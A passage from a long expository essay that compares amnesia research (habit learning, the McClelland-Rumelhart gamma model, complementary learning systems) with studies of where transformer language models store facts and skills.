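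The patients' strategies complicate the double dissociation further. Ramona Hopkins and colleagues (2004) found that patients with hippocampal damage from lack of oxygen were impaired both early and late in the task. A later analysis of the participants' answers showed that healthy people moved on to more complex rules from about the 40th trial, while the patients went from a rule to no recognizable rule as often as they switched to another rule. The patients seem to have lost track of what they had been trying. Shohamy, Myers and colleagues (2004) found in *Role of the Basal Ganglia in Category Learning* that most patients with Parkinson's disease instead kept to simple strategies that healthy people abandoned.

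Defenders of a separate habit system point out that Knowlton, Squire and Gluck had already noticed their amnesic patients falling behind after about 50 trials, and had attributed this to healthy people beginning to use declarative memory. On that view, the late difference shows only that conscious memory gives healthy people an advantage. Defenders also note that lack of oxygen can injure the striatum, so Ramona Hopkins's patients may have had damage there as well as in the hippocampus.

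A brain-imaging experiment by Foerde, Knowlton and Poldrack (2006) supports the first reply. Healthy players did as well with a distracting second task as without one, but they gained less conscious knowledge of the cards. Activity in the basal ganglia predicted their performance when they were distracted, whereas activity in the medial temporal lobe predicted it when they could concentrate. Healthy people apparently have two ways to learn the game and can learn it without relying on the conscious one.

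The results from Bayley's two patients make a strong case that habit learning exists in people, and they are better evidence against the critics' view than any result from the weather game. The patients did not remember that there was a task, so they could not have carried a conscious rule from one week to the next. The weather game is a poor measure of habit learning because a score of 65% can come from a habit, a rule or a few memorized cards.

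### When feedback comes late

Foerde, Race, Verfaellie and Shohamy (2013) found a more serious problem for the division. They varied the timing of feedback in a task where participants learned which flower went with which butterfly. With immediate feedback, the amnesic patients learned normally and the patients with Parkinson's disease did not. The pattern reversed when feedback was delayed, by seven seconds according to *A neurobiology of learning beyond the declarative non-declarative distinction*.

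A short delay made the medial temporal lobe necessary, which suggests that the striatum does not handle all gradual learning from feedback. *A neurobiology of learning beyond the declarative non-declarative distinction* uses this result to argue against dividing memory into declarative and nondeclarative kinds at all, since the striatum and the medial temporal lobe both learn from the consequences of actions.

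A less drastic reading is that the player may need the hippocampus to connect an outcome with a choice made several seconds earlier, just as it seems to be needed when a silent interval separates a warning sound from a shock. This reading keeps two systems but separates them by timing instead of by awareness. *Motivational Biases in Go and Nogo Learning From Immediate Versus Delayed Feedback* (2026) still describes the evidence in roughly this way. It adds that the two systems may share some mechanisms, since one electrical brain signal responds to unexpectedly good outcomes whether feedback is immediate or delayed.

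### Learning what something is worth

Amnesic patients have also had trouble learning values from feedback. In *Probabilistic value learning in medial temporal lobe amnesia*, Palombo, Patt and colleagues (2021) showed six amnesic patients and 14 healthy people four abstract patterns, each of which hid a number that changed from trial to trial. Participants guessed whether the number was above or below 10. For two of the patterns, it was above 10 on 75% of trials, and for the other two, it was below 10 on 75% of trials. About three seconds after each guess, the screen showed the number, along with a picture of a dollar bill if the guess was correct. Afterwards, participants saw two patterns side by side and chose the one they associated with larger numbers, without feedback.

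| Stage | Amnesic patients, correct | Healthy people, correct |
|---|---|---|
| First 48 trials | 51% | 55% |
| Second 48 trials | 53% | 68% |
| Third 48 trials | 63% | 77% |
| Choice between two patterns | 53% | 83% |

One explanation is again that the healthy people remembered individual trials. To answer it, Palombo and colleagues fitted a standard model of learning from reward, in which each choice has an expected value V that changes after every outcome:

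new V = V + α × (r − V)

Here r is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, α is the learning rate, and V starts at 0.5. In the first 48 trials, the median α was 0.02 for patients and 0.05 for healthy participants. At those rates, a win on the first trial would raise V to 0.51 for a patient and 0.525 for a healthy participant. Palombo and colleagues take this early difference as a sign that the patients' basic learning was slower, at a stage when memory for individual trials could not yet have helped either group much.

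This evidence is weak because both groups were close to chance in those trials, and the model described the patients' early answers only slightly better than a flat line at 50%. *Rapidly Measuring the Speed of Unconscious Learning* (2012) used a different experiment and reached the opposite conclusion, that amnesic people learn quickly. Half of Palombo's patients had also lost oxygen to the brain, which raises the same doubt about the striatum as before.

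Palombo and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus may be needed specifically for learning what something is worth. Amnesic patients learned the butterfly task, which involved no values, when feedback was immediate. But the number task differed in other ways too, including a three-second wait for feedback that may explain part of the patients' difficulty, so the suggestion needs a direct test. If it is right, amnesia would spare some habits but impair the learning of values, the opposite of what the analogy with language models requires.

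"Value" here, however, means only the size of a hidden number. Knowing that a pattern tends to hide large numbers is closer to knowing a fact than to liking the pattern.

### Whether a habit is a preference

Researchers often describe habit more broadly than their experiments justify. In the abstract of the 1996 study, Knowlton and colleagues write that the striatum is important for acquiring "nonmotor dispositions and tendencies". Squire went further after the eight-pair experiment, telling BioEd Online that habit learning is where "our preferences, dispositions, skills" arise. Meeter and colleagues use "disposition" more narrowly, to mean a certain probability of answering "sun" to a given set of cards.

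The weather game supports only that minimal sense. A player who learns to answer "rain" does not come to like rain. Bayley's patients reliably reached for one object of a pair, but when they saw all the objects at once, they could not pick out the ones they had been choosing for weeks, whereas someone who prefers tea to coffee can find the tea on a crowded shelf. Similarly, in the test with the overfed rat, a habit is behavior that continues after the animal has stopped wanting the result.

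Boswell passed a test of this kind. What he had learned from meeting people carried over to photographs of them, so it does not look like the kind of habit Bayley and colleagues describe. This makes the striatum a less satisfying explanation of his case than it first seems, because either it can support more flexible learning than they found or Boswell's liking depended on another part of the brain.

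A value has to be more general still. A person who values honesty applies it in new situations. For a language model, the comparable test is whether a tendency survives a change of wording. A model that declines a dangerous request but complies when the user rephrases it has something like the habit of Bayley's patients. If it declines however the request is worded, translated or disguised, it has something closer to a value. The survival of habits in amnesia is poor evidence about whether such a tendency would survive a loss of facts. Boswell's choice of friend, and the preference of Korsakoff patients for the man with the good biography, are closer human parallels.

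## Amnesia simulated in a network with one set of connections

Most of the explanations so far divide the brain into parts, so that an injury can destroy one kind of memory and leave another intact. McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Amnesia and Distributed Memory*, tried to explain amnesia without this division. They assumed that every memory, old or new, consists of small changes to the same set of connections, which is roughly how a language model stores what it learns. If such a network can lose some memories and keep others, the objection from shared weights is weaker than it looks.

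### Two facts about amnesia that seemed to conflict

Electroconvulsive therapy, a treatment for severe depression, can temporarily harm recent memories more than old ones, much as hippocampal damage does. In one study, patients who had just received the therapy remembered recent events less well than events from three to five years earlier. Most of the missing memories came back over the following months.

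If all memories share the same connections, it is hard to see how an injury could affect only recent ones, or how the lost memories could return. It seems more likely that recent memories have a separate store and that the injury cuts off access to it.

Patients' ability to learn from repetition suggested the opposite. H.M. often apologized to people for not recognizing them and blamed his poor memory. He had learned that he forgets things, although he could not remember any occasion when he had forgotten something. A network that changes very little with each event would behave this way. No single event would leave a usable trace, but the effects of what many events had in common would gradually add up.

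### Gamma

To reconcile the two facts, McClelland and Rumelhart proposed that the hippocampus supplies the rest of the brain with a substance they called gamma. In their model, learning adds receptors to a connection, and each receptor has three binding sites. A site works if a molecule of gamma is holding it in place or if it has become permanently fixed. They compare gamma to a clamp on a glued joint, which is needed only until the glue sets. New memories therefore need gamma both to have any effect at first and to become permanent.

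The probability p that gamma occupies an unfixed site depends on its concentration, γ:

p = γ / (1 + γ)

Normally γ is 1, so p is 0.5. A new receptor works only if gamma occupies all three of its sites, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125, so about an eighth of a new memory trace is working at any moment. If an injury cuts γ to a ninth of its normal level, p falls to 0.1 and the working fraction falls to 0.001. The patient's brain still adds as many receptors as before, but the trace is 125 times weaker.

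Old memories survive because their sites are already fixed. Memories of intermediate age have both fixed and unfixed sites. Receptors at the unfixed sites stop working when gamma runs low, but they decay slowly and can work again when gamma returns.

In this model, amnesia both hides and erases memories. A receptor with no fixed sites has about a 1.5% chance of disappearing each hour, which leaves a hundred-thousandth of the original trace after a month. A fully fixed trace loses less than 1% in the same time. When McClelland and Rumelhart simulated recovery, memories that were at least a year old at the time of the injury came back almost completely, even after a year of amnesia. Most of a memory from the day of the injury was gone after a month. This fits the observation that people with head injuries often recover their older memories but never remember the injury itself.

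Gamma is hypothetical, and McClelland and Rumelhart chose its properties to fit the patient data. The model also gets some of the timing wrong. Some studies found that amnesic patients forget unusually fast over hours, but in the simulation their forgetting differs from normal only after about ten days. McClelland and Rumelhart suggested adding a second, faster stage of consolidation.

A more serious limitation is that they calculated the strength of a trace directly from their equations and did not put gamma into a working network. The calculations show that shared storage is compatible with the loss and return of recent memories, but not that a network could hold thousands of memories in the same connections without the new ones damaging the old.

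### Smaller changes to the weights

For learning after the injury, McClelland and Rumelhart did use a network. It had 16 units, each connected to all the others, and it learned by the delta rule:

Δw<sub>ij</sub> = η × δ<sub>i</sub> × a<sub>j</sub>

Here Δw<sub>ij</sub> is the change in the weight from unit j to unit i, and a<sub>j</sub> is the activity of unit j. The error δ<sub>i</sub> is the difference between unit i's input from outside and its input from the other units. If the network already predicts the pattern correctly, the error is zero and the weights don't change. η sets the size of the step, as it does in training a language model.

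McClelland and Rumelhart's "limited increment hypothesis" is that amnesia amounts to a smaller learning rate, η. An invented example shows why this might do little harm to some kinds of learning. Suppose a single weight represents the usual length of a movement and has settled at 40 in two networks, one normal and one "amnesic". Both then receive a movement of 50. The weight rises to 45 in the normal network, where η is 0.5, but only to 40.5 in the amnesic one, where η is 0.05. The normal network has a clear trace of the latest movement, but its estimate of the average is now worse.

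Neal Cohen had found something similar in amnesic patients. In an experiment described in his 1981 dissertation, people moved a lever until it hit a stop. Cohen then returned the lever to its starting position, removed the stop and, after a delay, asked them to repeat the movement. After every three trials, he also asked for the average of all the movements so far. When the delay was very short, amnesic patients repeated single movements as accurately as the comparison group, but they were far less accurate after longer delays.

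The patients' averages were normal. In the parts of the experiment with long movements, the patients averaged 41.3 degrees and the comparison group averaged 42.6. In the parts with short movements, the averages were 30.6 and 30.8.

To simulate this, McClelland and Rumelhart showed their network a long series of patterns, each a different distortion of one prototype. They ran the series with three values of η. After each trial they switched learning off and measured how strongly the network responded to the pattern it had just seen and to the prototype, which it had never seen. The network responded much more strongly to the latest pattern with a large η than with a small one. Within a few trials, however, its response to the prototype was as good with a small η as with a large one, and later it was slightly better. The "amnesic" network, with its small η, had therefore learned what the patterns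 had in common even though it had lost the individual events.

The network matches Cohen's patients well but not perfectly. The patients' answers followed the change from long movements to short ones, whereas a network with a very small η would take a while to adjust. Some patients, when asked for an average, may also have just repeated the last movement they could still feel in their arm, which would have given nearly the right answer.

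Experiments on rats by David Olton and colleagues fit the account better. The rats ran mazes with two choice points. At one, the correct turn never changed, and at the other it depended on what the rat had done on the previous trial. Rats with hippocampal damage performed close to chance on the changing turn, even if they had mastered it before surgery. They still made the constant turn correctly if they had learned it before surgery. If they had not, they learned it slowly and eventually did as well as healthy rats. One network with a small η would produce both results, because only the changing turn requires a strong trace of a single event.

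### Skills that patients learn at a normal rate

The simulation did not fully reproduce the finding that amnesic patients learn some skills as quickly as healthy people. Cohen and Squire (1980) had both groups read words in mirror writing. Healthy people did better on repeated words, but both groups improved equally on new ones. As a rough equivalent of the new words, McClelland and Rumelhart tested their network on new distortions of the prototype. Networks with different values of η reached about the same level, but the normal one reached it sooner.

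They admitted that this "does not capture spared learning of skills perfectly" and that they had no version of the model in which η made no difference. They hoped that a skill might consist of many small skills, which would make the gap too small to notice, or that a more complex network would behave differently.

They also considered that they might be wrong and that the brain does learn skills in a separate system. Their simulation suggested why it might. Large weight changes are good for storing a particular event, but they interfere with the search for weights that work across many cases. A brain could therefore benefit if some parts changed quickly and others slowly. McClelland developed this idea with other colleagues nine years later.

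### An aversion formed in one trial

The hypothesis explains some of the emotional cases well. A network with a small η would lose memories of Boswell's separate meetings with the kind staff member but keep what they had in common, just as the 16-unit network kept the prototype. This explanation doesn't depend on an intact amygdala, which Boswell lacked.

Gradual learning does not obviously explain the aversion of Claparède's patient, because he pricked her only once and there was no series of events to average. In the gamma model, the working trace of whatever she learned from the prick would have been 125 times weaker than normal.

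If one η governs all the connections, unusually large weight changes caused by pain would not explain why she was wary but had no memory of the pin, because they would strengthen the memory as well as the wariness. Another possible explanation comes from a footnote by McClelland and Rumelhart about priming. Seeing a word once helps a person identify it later, and amnesic patients show this effect normally after a single exposure. McClelland and Rumelhart suggest that priming may depend less on the absolute size of a weight change than on its size relative to the changes caused by other items.

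A tiny difference in the weights could explain a preference between two similar alternatives, such as the photographs of the good man and the bad man that Korsakoff patients saw, if nothing else favors either face. Refusing a handshake is harder to explain this way, because accepting one is a lifelong habit that a tiny change would have to overcome.

*Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) cites an experiment in which Kim and Fanselow gave rats shocks paired with a tone and later damaged the hippocampus. If the damage came within a day, the rats no longer feared the place where they had been shocked, but they still feared the tone. Both fears came from the same shocks and were equally old, so a shortage of gamma should have weakened both. Defenders of the model could say that fear of a tone uses connections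 that do not need gamma, but that would reintroduce a separate system for emotional learning.

A smaller η also cannot explain S.M., who learned which color preceded the horn but did not sweat when that color appeared. Reducing one setting throughout a network may harm memory for events more than memory for averages, but it would not explain the opposite result. The small-change account therefore plausibly explains likes and habits that build up over many occasions. For fear learned quickly from a simple signal, the evidence still favors a separate contribution from the amygdala.

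### Opposite deficits from one network

McClelland and Rumelhart simulated a dissociation in one direction. In 1995, the psychologist David Plaut claimed to have found a double dissociation in a network without separate modules. He was interested in two patients with reading disorders. C.A.V. could read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while P.W. could read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones.

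*Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) describes Plaut's network, which learned to convert the letters of 40 words into meanings and the meanings into sounds. It represented each meaning as a set of features, and concrete words had more features than abstract ones. "Clean-up" units corrected errors in a meaning by moving it toward one the network had learned. Removing connections that led from the letters mostly impaired the reading of abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mostly impaired the reading of concrete words. The network had not been designed with separate parts for the two kinds of words, but concrete words relied more on the clean-up units because they had more features for those units to work with.

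Bullinaria replies that the two places Plaut damaged did different jobs, so the disagreement is largely about whether to call them modules. He also warns that in a small network, a single unit can matter so much that it acts as a module. Removing a few such units can produce a deficit in either direction by chance. In earlier work with Nick Chater, he had found that these double dissociations disappeared as the networks grew, and items that followed a rule always outlasted the exceptions, whichever connections they removed. To be safe, he says, a model may need tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires.

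Bullinaria found one way around this result. He trained a network with 100 hidden units on 200 regular items and 20 irregular ones, and varied how often the irregular items appeared. When they appeared about 30 times as often as the regular ones, light damage mostly removed regular items and heavy damage mostly removed irregular ones. Two patients with different amounts of damage to the same network could therefore show opposite deficits. The effect depends on a careful balance between frequency and regularity, but he points out that real languages have a similar balance, since irregular words tend to survive only if people use them often.

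Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, repeated Plaut's test in a simpler network, with one layer for letters, one for meaning and no layer between them. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each and treated the resulting 100 networks as patients, removing 10% to 80% of the connections at random. Damage to the connections from letters to meaning usually harmed abstract words more, but at every level of damage some networks did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections within the meaning layer disproportionately harmed only concrete words.

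This is weaker evidence than the title suggests. Malharin and colleagues counted a network as having a selective deficit if its error was larger for one type of word, however small the difference, so random damage is likely to produce the unusual deficit in some of 100 networks. Their more informative result is that the two sets of connections came to do partly different work, although the design assigned neither to concrete or abstract words.

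McClelland and Lupyan give a clearer demonstration in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*. They trained a network to form the past tense of English verbs, both regular ones such as "liked" and exceptions. In one condition they removed 80% of its connections before training. In another they kept all the connections but hid the regular ending 60% of the time, to imitate a child who has trouble hearing the last sound of "liked".

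| Network | Regular verbs correct | Exceptions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100% | 100% |
| 80% of connections removed | 75% | 22% |
| Regular ending often missing | 38% | 97% |

One network handled both regular verbs and exceptions, though someone who saw only the last two rows might conclude that they depend on different systems. The contrast came from impairing the network in two different ways. McClelland and Lupyan do not defend the simulation as a realistic model of any child, and they impaired the network before it learned, whereas most amnesic patients were adults when they fell ill. Their logical point does not depend on either detail, and it also applies to language models, where researchers may use one method to remove facts and a quite different one to change behavior.

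### A single memory with a weaker setting

Some psychologists have used the same strategy to argue against the claim that amnesic patients keep a separate system for learning categories. Knowlton and Squire (1993) found that patients could sort new items into a learned category about as well as healthy people, but were poor at recognizing the items they had studied.

Nosofsky and Zaki (1998), in *Dissociations Between Categorization and Recognition in Amnesic and Normal Individuals*, explained both results with one store of remembered examples. In models of this type, a person judges an item by its similarity to all the stored examples. Similarity falls with the distance d between two items as e<sup>−cd</sup>, where c is the sensitivity of memory. A low c makes different items look alike.

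Suppose, using invented distances, that a studied item is at distance 0 from its stored copy, a new member of the category is at distance 1 and an unrelated item is at distance 5. When c is 1, their similarities to the stored copy are 1, 0.37 and 0.007. When c is 0.3, they are 1, 0.74 and 0.22. The studied item and the new member are now hard to tell apart, which harms recognition. But the new member is still more than three times as similar to the stored copy as the unrelated item is, so sorting can remain fairly accurate.

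Nosofsky and Zaki then weakened the memories of healthy people by making them wait before the tests. The results closely matched those of Knowlton and Squire's patients and comparison participants. Since the volunteers were healthy, the pattern does not require the loss of a memory system.

*Journey to the center of the category*, a reply to this account, reports that when people sort items, they often favor those near the center of a category much more strongly than an average of stored examples would predict. It concludes that people compare an item with a prototype when they sort, and draw on memorized examples when they recognize. This is a good objection to a model that stores only examples, but a weaker one to McClelland and Rumelhart's network, which responded strongly to a prototype without a separate system for prototypes.

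Kinder and Shanks (2001), in *Amnesia and the declarative/nondeclarative distinction*, used a network that learns sequences. They modeled experiments in which people study letter strings such as VXVS, learn that the strings follow hidden rules, and then try to pick out new strings that follow them. Amnesic patients do this about as well as healthy people but are worse at recognizing the strings they studied. Kinder and Shanks reproduced this pattern by lowering the network's learning rate, the same η as before. They also reproduced normal priming alongside poor recognition, and concluded that amnesia is a "nonselective" deficit. In 2003, according to Ritchie (2006) in *Amnesia, Memory, and the Implicit/Explicit Learning Distinction*, they extended the work on priming to an experiment that included H.M.

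Ritchie argues that a model that matches the patients' scores explains their amnesia only if something resembling the actual injury causes the model's deficit. Amnesia usually results from injury to particular places in the brain, whereas a learning rate applies to a whole network. Kinder and Shanks reported that removing some of the network's units had similar effects, but they did not publish the figures. Ritchie also doubts that removing arbitrary units is comparable to hippocampal damage.

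His requirement is reasonable, though a local injury can have widespread effects. In Parkinson's disease, for instance, the loss of dopamine disturbs areas that the disease has not destroyed. Damage to the hippocampus would similarly reduce learning wherever the brain used gamma. But McClelland and Rumelhart had no evidence that such a substance exists.

The experiment that Kinder and Shanks modeled in 2003 also included a patient with the opposite problem. L.H., who had damage to the occipital lobes at the back of the brain, showed impaired visual priming, whereas H.M.'s was normal. A lower learning rate alone can't account for both patients, so a single-system model needs a second kind of damage, such as poor visual input. *Reinterpreting selective impairments in memory*, a University of Manitoba thesis, describes a single-system model with a similar limit. The model, which treats amnesia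 as poor encoding, reproduced the difference between sorting and recognizing, but not the double dissociation between identifying briefly flashed items and recognizing them.

### Why one network may not be enough

McClelland himself made the strongest case for two systems. In the 1995 paper, he and his colleagues asked why the brain has a hippocampus if memories end up in the neocortex. They answered that a single network can't both learn a new event immediately and preserve what it has already learned.

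A network with two weights is enough to show the problem. Its output is w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub>. Item A has the inputs (1, 1) and should give 1, while item B has the inputs (1, 0) and should give 0. Suppose the network has already learned A, with both weights at 0.5. Training it on B alone lowers w<sub>1</sub> to 0 and does not affect w<sub>2</sub>. B is now correct, but A gives 0.5 instead of 1. If training alternates between A and B in small steps, the weights settle at 0 and 1, and both answers are correct.

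In larger networks the loss of old knowledge can be almost total, and researchers call this catastrophic interference. McClelland and colleagues illustrated it with a network trained on simple facts about plants and animals, for example that a robin can grow, move and fly. They then introduced the penguin, a bird that swims and cannot fly. When they trained the network on the penguin alone, it learned quickly but its knowledge of other animals deteriorated. When they mixed the penguin with the old examples, a method they call interleaved learning, the network learned more slowly but kept most of its earlier knowledge.

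In this theory, the neocortex learns in small steps and finds the structure that many experiences share. The hippocampus stores a new event quickly. It represents each combination of features with only a few active cells, so the patterns for similar events overlap little and interfere less. It later reactivates the event, for example during sleep, and the neocortex learns a little from each repetition. Evidence from rats supports part of this theory. Their hippocampal cells repeat activity patterns from a recent exploration while the animals rest or sleep. In 1995, there was little direct evidence that these repetitions train the neocortex.

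A defender of the single network could answer that interference depends on the order of training as well as on the network. The two-weight network had no trouble when training alternated between A and B. Developers of language models mix their training texts for a similar reason, and the models don't need a counterpart to the hippocampus as long as they don't have to learn permanently from a single conversation. This answer fails for animals, because an animal may meet a predator only once and can't arrange to repeat its old experiences.

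Each connection in the 1986 model holds both recent, temporary changes and old, permanent ones, which offers another possible answer. But the temporary changes would still disturb the network's output while they lasted, and McClelland and Rumelhart never tested gamma in a network where this could happen. The survival of older memories does not favor either theory, because both predict it.

Even if the brain needs two learning systems, McClelland and colleagues divide them into fast and slow, whereas the amnesia analogy requires a division between facts and feelings. In this account, the memory of a family party, Neil Armstrong's words on the moon and the fact that giraffes have long necks all depend on the hippocampus at first and can all end up in the neocortex. Skills also build up in the neocortex through small changes. A standard language model resembles the slow system alone, so the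 theory gives no reason to expect the model's facts and dispositions to be separate.

### What this means for the shared-weights objection

The simulations do not refute the objection, but they confirm that its conclusion is limited. A network with shared connections can still show a dissociation, so a dissociation alone does not prove that there are separate systems. If an experimenter removes facts from a language model and its character survives, the cause might be specialized weights, but the character might also have been more robust than the facts, or the method of removal might not have disturbed it.

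The simulations also suggest that what a network retains may depend more on repetition and general rules than on whether it is a fact or a disposition. McClelland and Rumelhart's network lost single events and kept whatever recurred. A language model learns from many texts that Paris is the capital of France, so this fact is as much a product of repetition as the model's politeness. In Bullinaria's networks, items that were frequent or followed a general rule lasted longest. If language models behave similarly, broad damage to their weights should remove rarely mentioned facts before well-known facts and consistently trained dispositions. Simulations of general damage can't predict the effects of a method that targets chosen facts, which could be quite different.

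## Fine-tuning different parts of one language model

The simulations of amnesia used small networks built for a single task. A transformer is much larger and has distinct parts, its attention and MLP layers, but nobody assigned facts to one and skills to the other. *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training produces such a division anyway. The idea came from research on patients, and the paper cites the amnesic people who learned to read mirror writing and the double dissociation that Knowlton and colleagues found with the weather game.

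Their method treats each attention layer as two pairs of weights. The query and key weights determine which earlier words the model draws on at each point in a text. The value and output weights determine what information it takes from those words. In the sentence about the trophy and the case, the query-key weights would link "it" to "trophy", and the value-output weights would determine what the model carries over from "trophy" to "it".

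### Earlier attempts to locate facts

The idea that MLP layers store facts is several years older. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Mor Geva and colleagues pointed out that an MLP layer, also called a feed-forward layer, has almost the same equations as a key-value memory, which retrieves a stored value when its key matches the input. They conjectured that each key responds to a pattern in the text and that its value favors the words that tend to follow that pattern.

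Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for individual facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle", and recorded its internal activity. Then they ran the prompt again with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", which usually made the model fail. In a third run they kept the noise but restored the original activity at one place in the network. If "Seattle" became more likely again, that place had carried information about the answer.

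Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring MLP activity in the middle layers, at the last word of the subject's name, recovered up to 6.6 points. Restoring attention there recovered only 1.6, though attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues could also rewrite a fact by changing one MLP layer, for example so that the model placed the Space Needle in Paris. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduces the tracing results in a newer model, Gemma-2-2B.

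*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that successfully editing a fact in one layer doesn't show that the model stored it there. The researchers used tracing to estimate where the model GPT-J stored each of 652 facts, then tried to edit each fact at several layers. At layer 6, where such edits are usually made, edits were slightly less successful for facts that the tracing had placed there more strongly (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and the tracing result for each fact added only 0.1 percentage points.

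This is a strong objection to claims about particular layers. It does little to undermine the claim that MLP layers in general store facts, because Hase and colleagues traced only MLP layers and compared them with one another.

Later experiments support the general claim but show that attention layers can memorize too. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, left some parts of a transformer at their random starting values and trained the rest to memorize 262,144 arbitrary pairs. The model stored 2.98 bits per trained parameter when fully trained, 2.25 with the query and key weights frozen, and only 1.13 with the MLP layers frozen. *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (2024) shows that attention can memorize associations in a model without MLP layers.

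The most direct evidence comes from Nguyen, Norman and Reddy's *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026). They trained a one-layer transformer on random strings of 100 binary digits, then switched to a new set of strings until the model had forgotten the first set. They then combined the attention weights from the end of training with the MLP weights saved before the switch. Without further training, this hybrid recalled the first set at better than chance. The result is modest, but the old MLP weights must have held information about the old strings, and the later attention weights could still make some use of it.

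### Random sequences and paths through a graph

Peng and colleagues needed to test factual memory and skill separately, so that a model could not use reasoning to pass the memory test or memory to pass the skill test. They trained a transformer with 25 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, from scratch so that they knew everything in its training data.

For factual memory, the model had to memorize sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Such sequences contain no pattern, so the model can continue one correctly only if it has memorized it. Picking out one token from 2,048 takes 11 bits of information, since 2<sup>11</sup> = 2,048. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the amount it has memorized about that token is

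11 + log<sub>2</sub> p

A model that has learned nothing gives each token a probability of 1/2,048, which scores 0 bits. A probability of 1/2 scores 10 bits, and a probability of 1 scores 11. The researchers added these scores over the 63 tokens after the first, so a perfectly memorized sequence scores 693 bits.

The test of skill used graphs, which are sets of points (here 32) with links between some of them. The prompt described a graph and named a starting point and a target, and the model had to write out the links that a search procedure would follow from one to the other. Breadth-first search visits everything near the start before going farther, while depth-first search follows one path as far as it goes and then backs up. The model got credit only if every link was right, and all the test graphs were new to it.

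In the first stage, the researchers trained the whole model to memorize about 196,000 sequences and to perform breadth-first search. They deliberately gave it about one and a half times as much to memorize as it could hold. After training, the model traced 93.25% of new graphs correctly and held 3.60 bits per parameter.

In the second stage, the researchers froze all the weights except one group and trained the model on either depth-first search or a new set of sequences. The MLP layers contain 15.7 million weights, and each of the two attention groups contains 4.2 million. To make the comparison fairer, they also ran versions in which only about 4.2 million MLP weights could change.

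### What each part learned, and at what cost

| Weights updated | New sequences learned, bits per trained parameter | Depth-first search, correct | Old sequences kept after learning depth-first search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-key | 1.54 | about 91% | 54% |
| Value-output | 2.30 | about 91% | 19% |
| All MLP weights | 2.80 | 90.5% | 28% |
| 4.2 million MLP weights | 2.70 | about 86% | 39% |

The first two columns of results show a double dissociation in learning. MLP layers learned the most new sequences for their size, and attention weights learned the new procedure best. The sequence result is more convincing because the gap is wide, especially between MLP and query-key weights. Attention's advantage on the procedure is less than a percentage point when all the MLP weights can change, and about five points when equal numbers of attention and MLP weights can change.

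In the last column, training only the value-output weights left 19% of the old material readable, less than training the MLP layers did. This is harder to explain, because if the MLP layers hold the sequences, training only attention weights should do the sequences little harm. Training the query-key weights taught the model the same procedure equally well and left 54% readable. The same pattern appeared when the model had only half as much to memorize as it could hold, so overcrowding does not explain it.

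Even the mildest of these updates caused the model to lose nearly half of what it had memorized.

The model's search skill suffered more in the other direction, when it learned new sequences. Afterward it could no longer trace a whole path by breadth-first search, whichever weights had been updated. When models were given the correct path so far and asked only for the next token, accuracy was 49.0% after updates to all the MLP weights and 59.5% after the smaller MLP update. It was 22.8% after query-key updates and almost zero after value-output updates. The skill apparently depended more on attention than on the MLP layers.

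### Storage and access

Peng and colleagues wanted to find out why the value-output weights mattered so much to old memories, so they reset one part of a trained model to random values, briefly retrained the whole model and measured what the model recovered.

With breadth-first search, the model eventually recovered after every reset, so the researchers compared how quickly it did so. Recovery was fastest after resetting the MLP layers, followed by the value-output weights, the query-key weights, and finally all the attention weights together. They concluded that most of the procedure was in the attention weights, and that the MLP layers played a supporting role that was easy to rebuild.

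For the random sequences, the researchers used a model trained only on sequences. After each reset, they retrained it on 10% of the sequences and tested it on the other 90%. Nobody can work out one random sequence from another, so anything that returned in that 90% must have survived in the parts they had not reset. The same reasoning applies to W.J., who regained her memories after a head injury.

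| Amount the model had memorized | MLP reset | Query-key reset | Value-output reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of what the query-key weights alone could hold | 0.00% | 42.45% | 35.39% |
| 75% of what the MLP layers alone could hold | 0.02% | 2.91% | 4.89% |
| 1.5 times what the whole model could hold | 0.26% | about 1.8% | about 1.8% |

The first row is the clearest. The two attention groups, the query-key weights and the value-output weights, were each large enough to hold the sequences. But more than a third of the sequences came back after the researchers reset either group, and none came back after they reset the MLP layers. This suggests that the model stored the sequences in the MLP layers and used attention to reach them, so a little retraining could restore access to the sequences but not the sequences themselves.

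The other rows are less informative because recovery is below 5% throughout. Peng and colleagues take the rise in the MLP column as a sign that attention stores the overflow when the MLP layers are full, but that rise is only about a quarter of one percent.

In a further experiment on the heavily loaded model, the researchers mixed 1% of the old sequences into the training on depth-first search. The value-output version then kept about 76% of the old material instead of 19%, the query-key version 80% and the MLP version 56%. Relearning the replayed sequences can't explain this, since even perfect recall of them would amount to less than 2% of what the model had held. The value-output version gained the most, which fits the idea that those weights mainly provide access to stored material.

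However, the old sequences were part of the training from the start, so they may have prevented the loss instead of reversing it. The result shows that including a few old sequences is enough to keep most of the old material readable, but not that the material remained hidden in the version trained without them.

### Forgetting that a little retraining reverses

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested whether a model still held facts it appeared to have forgotten. They trained the model on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

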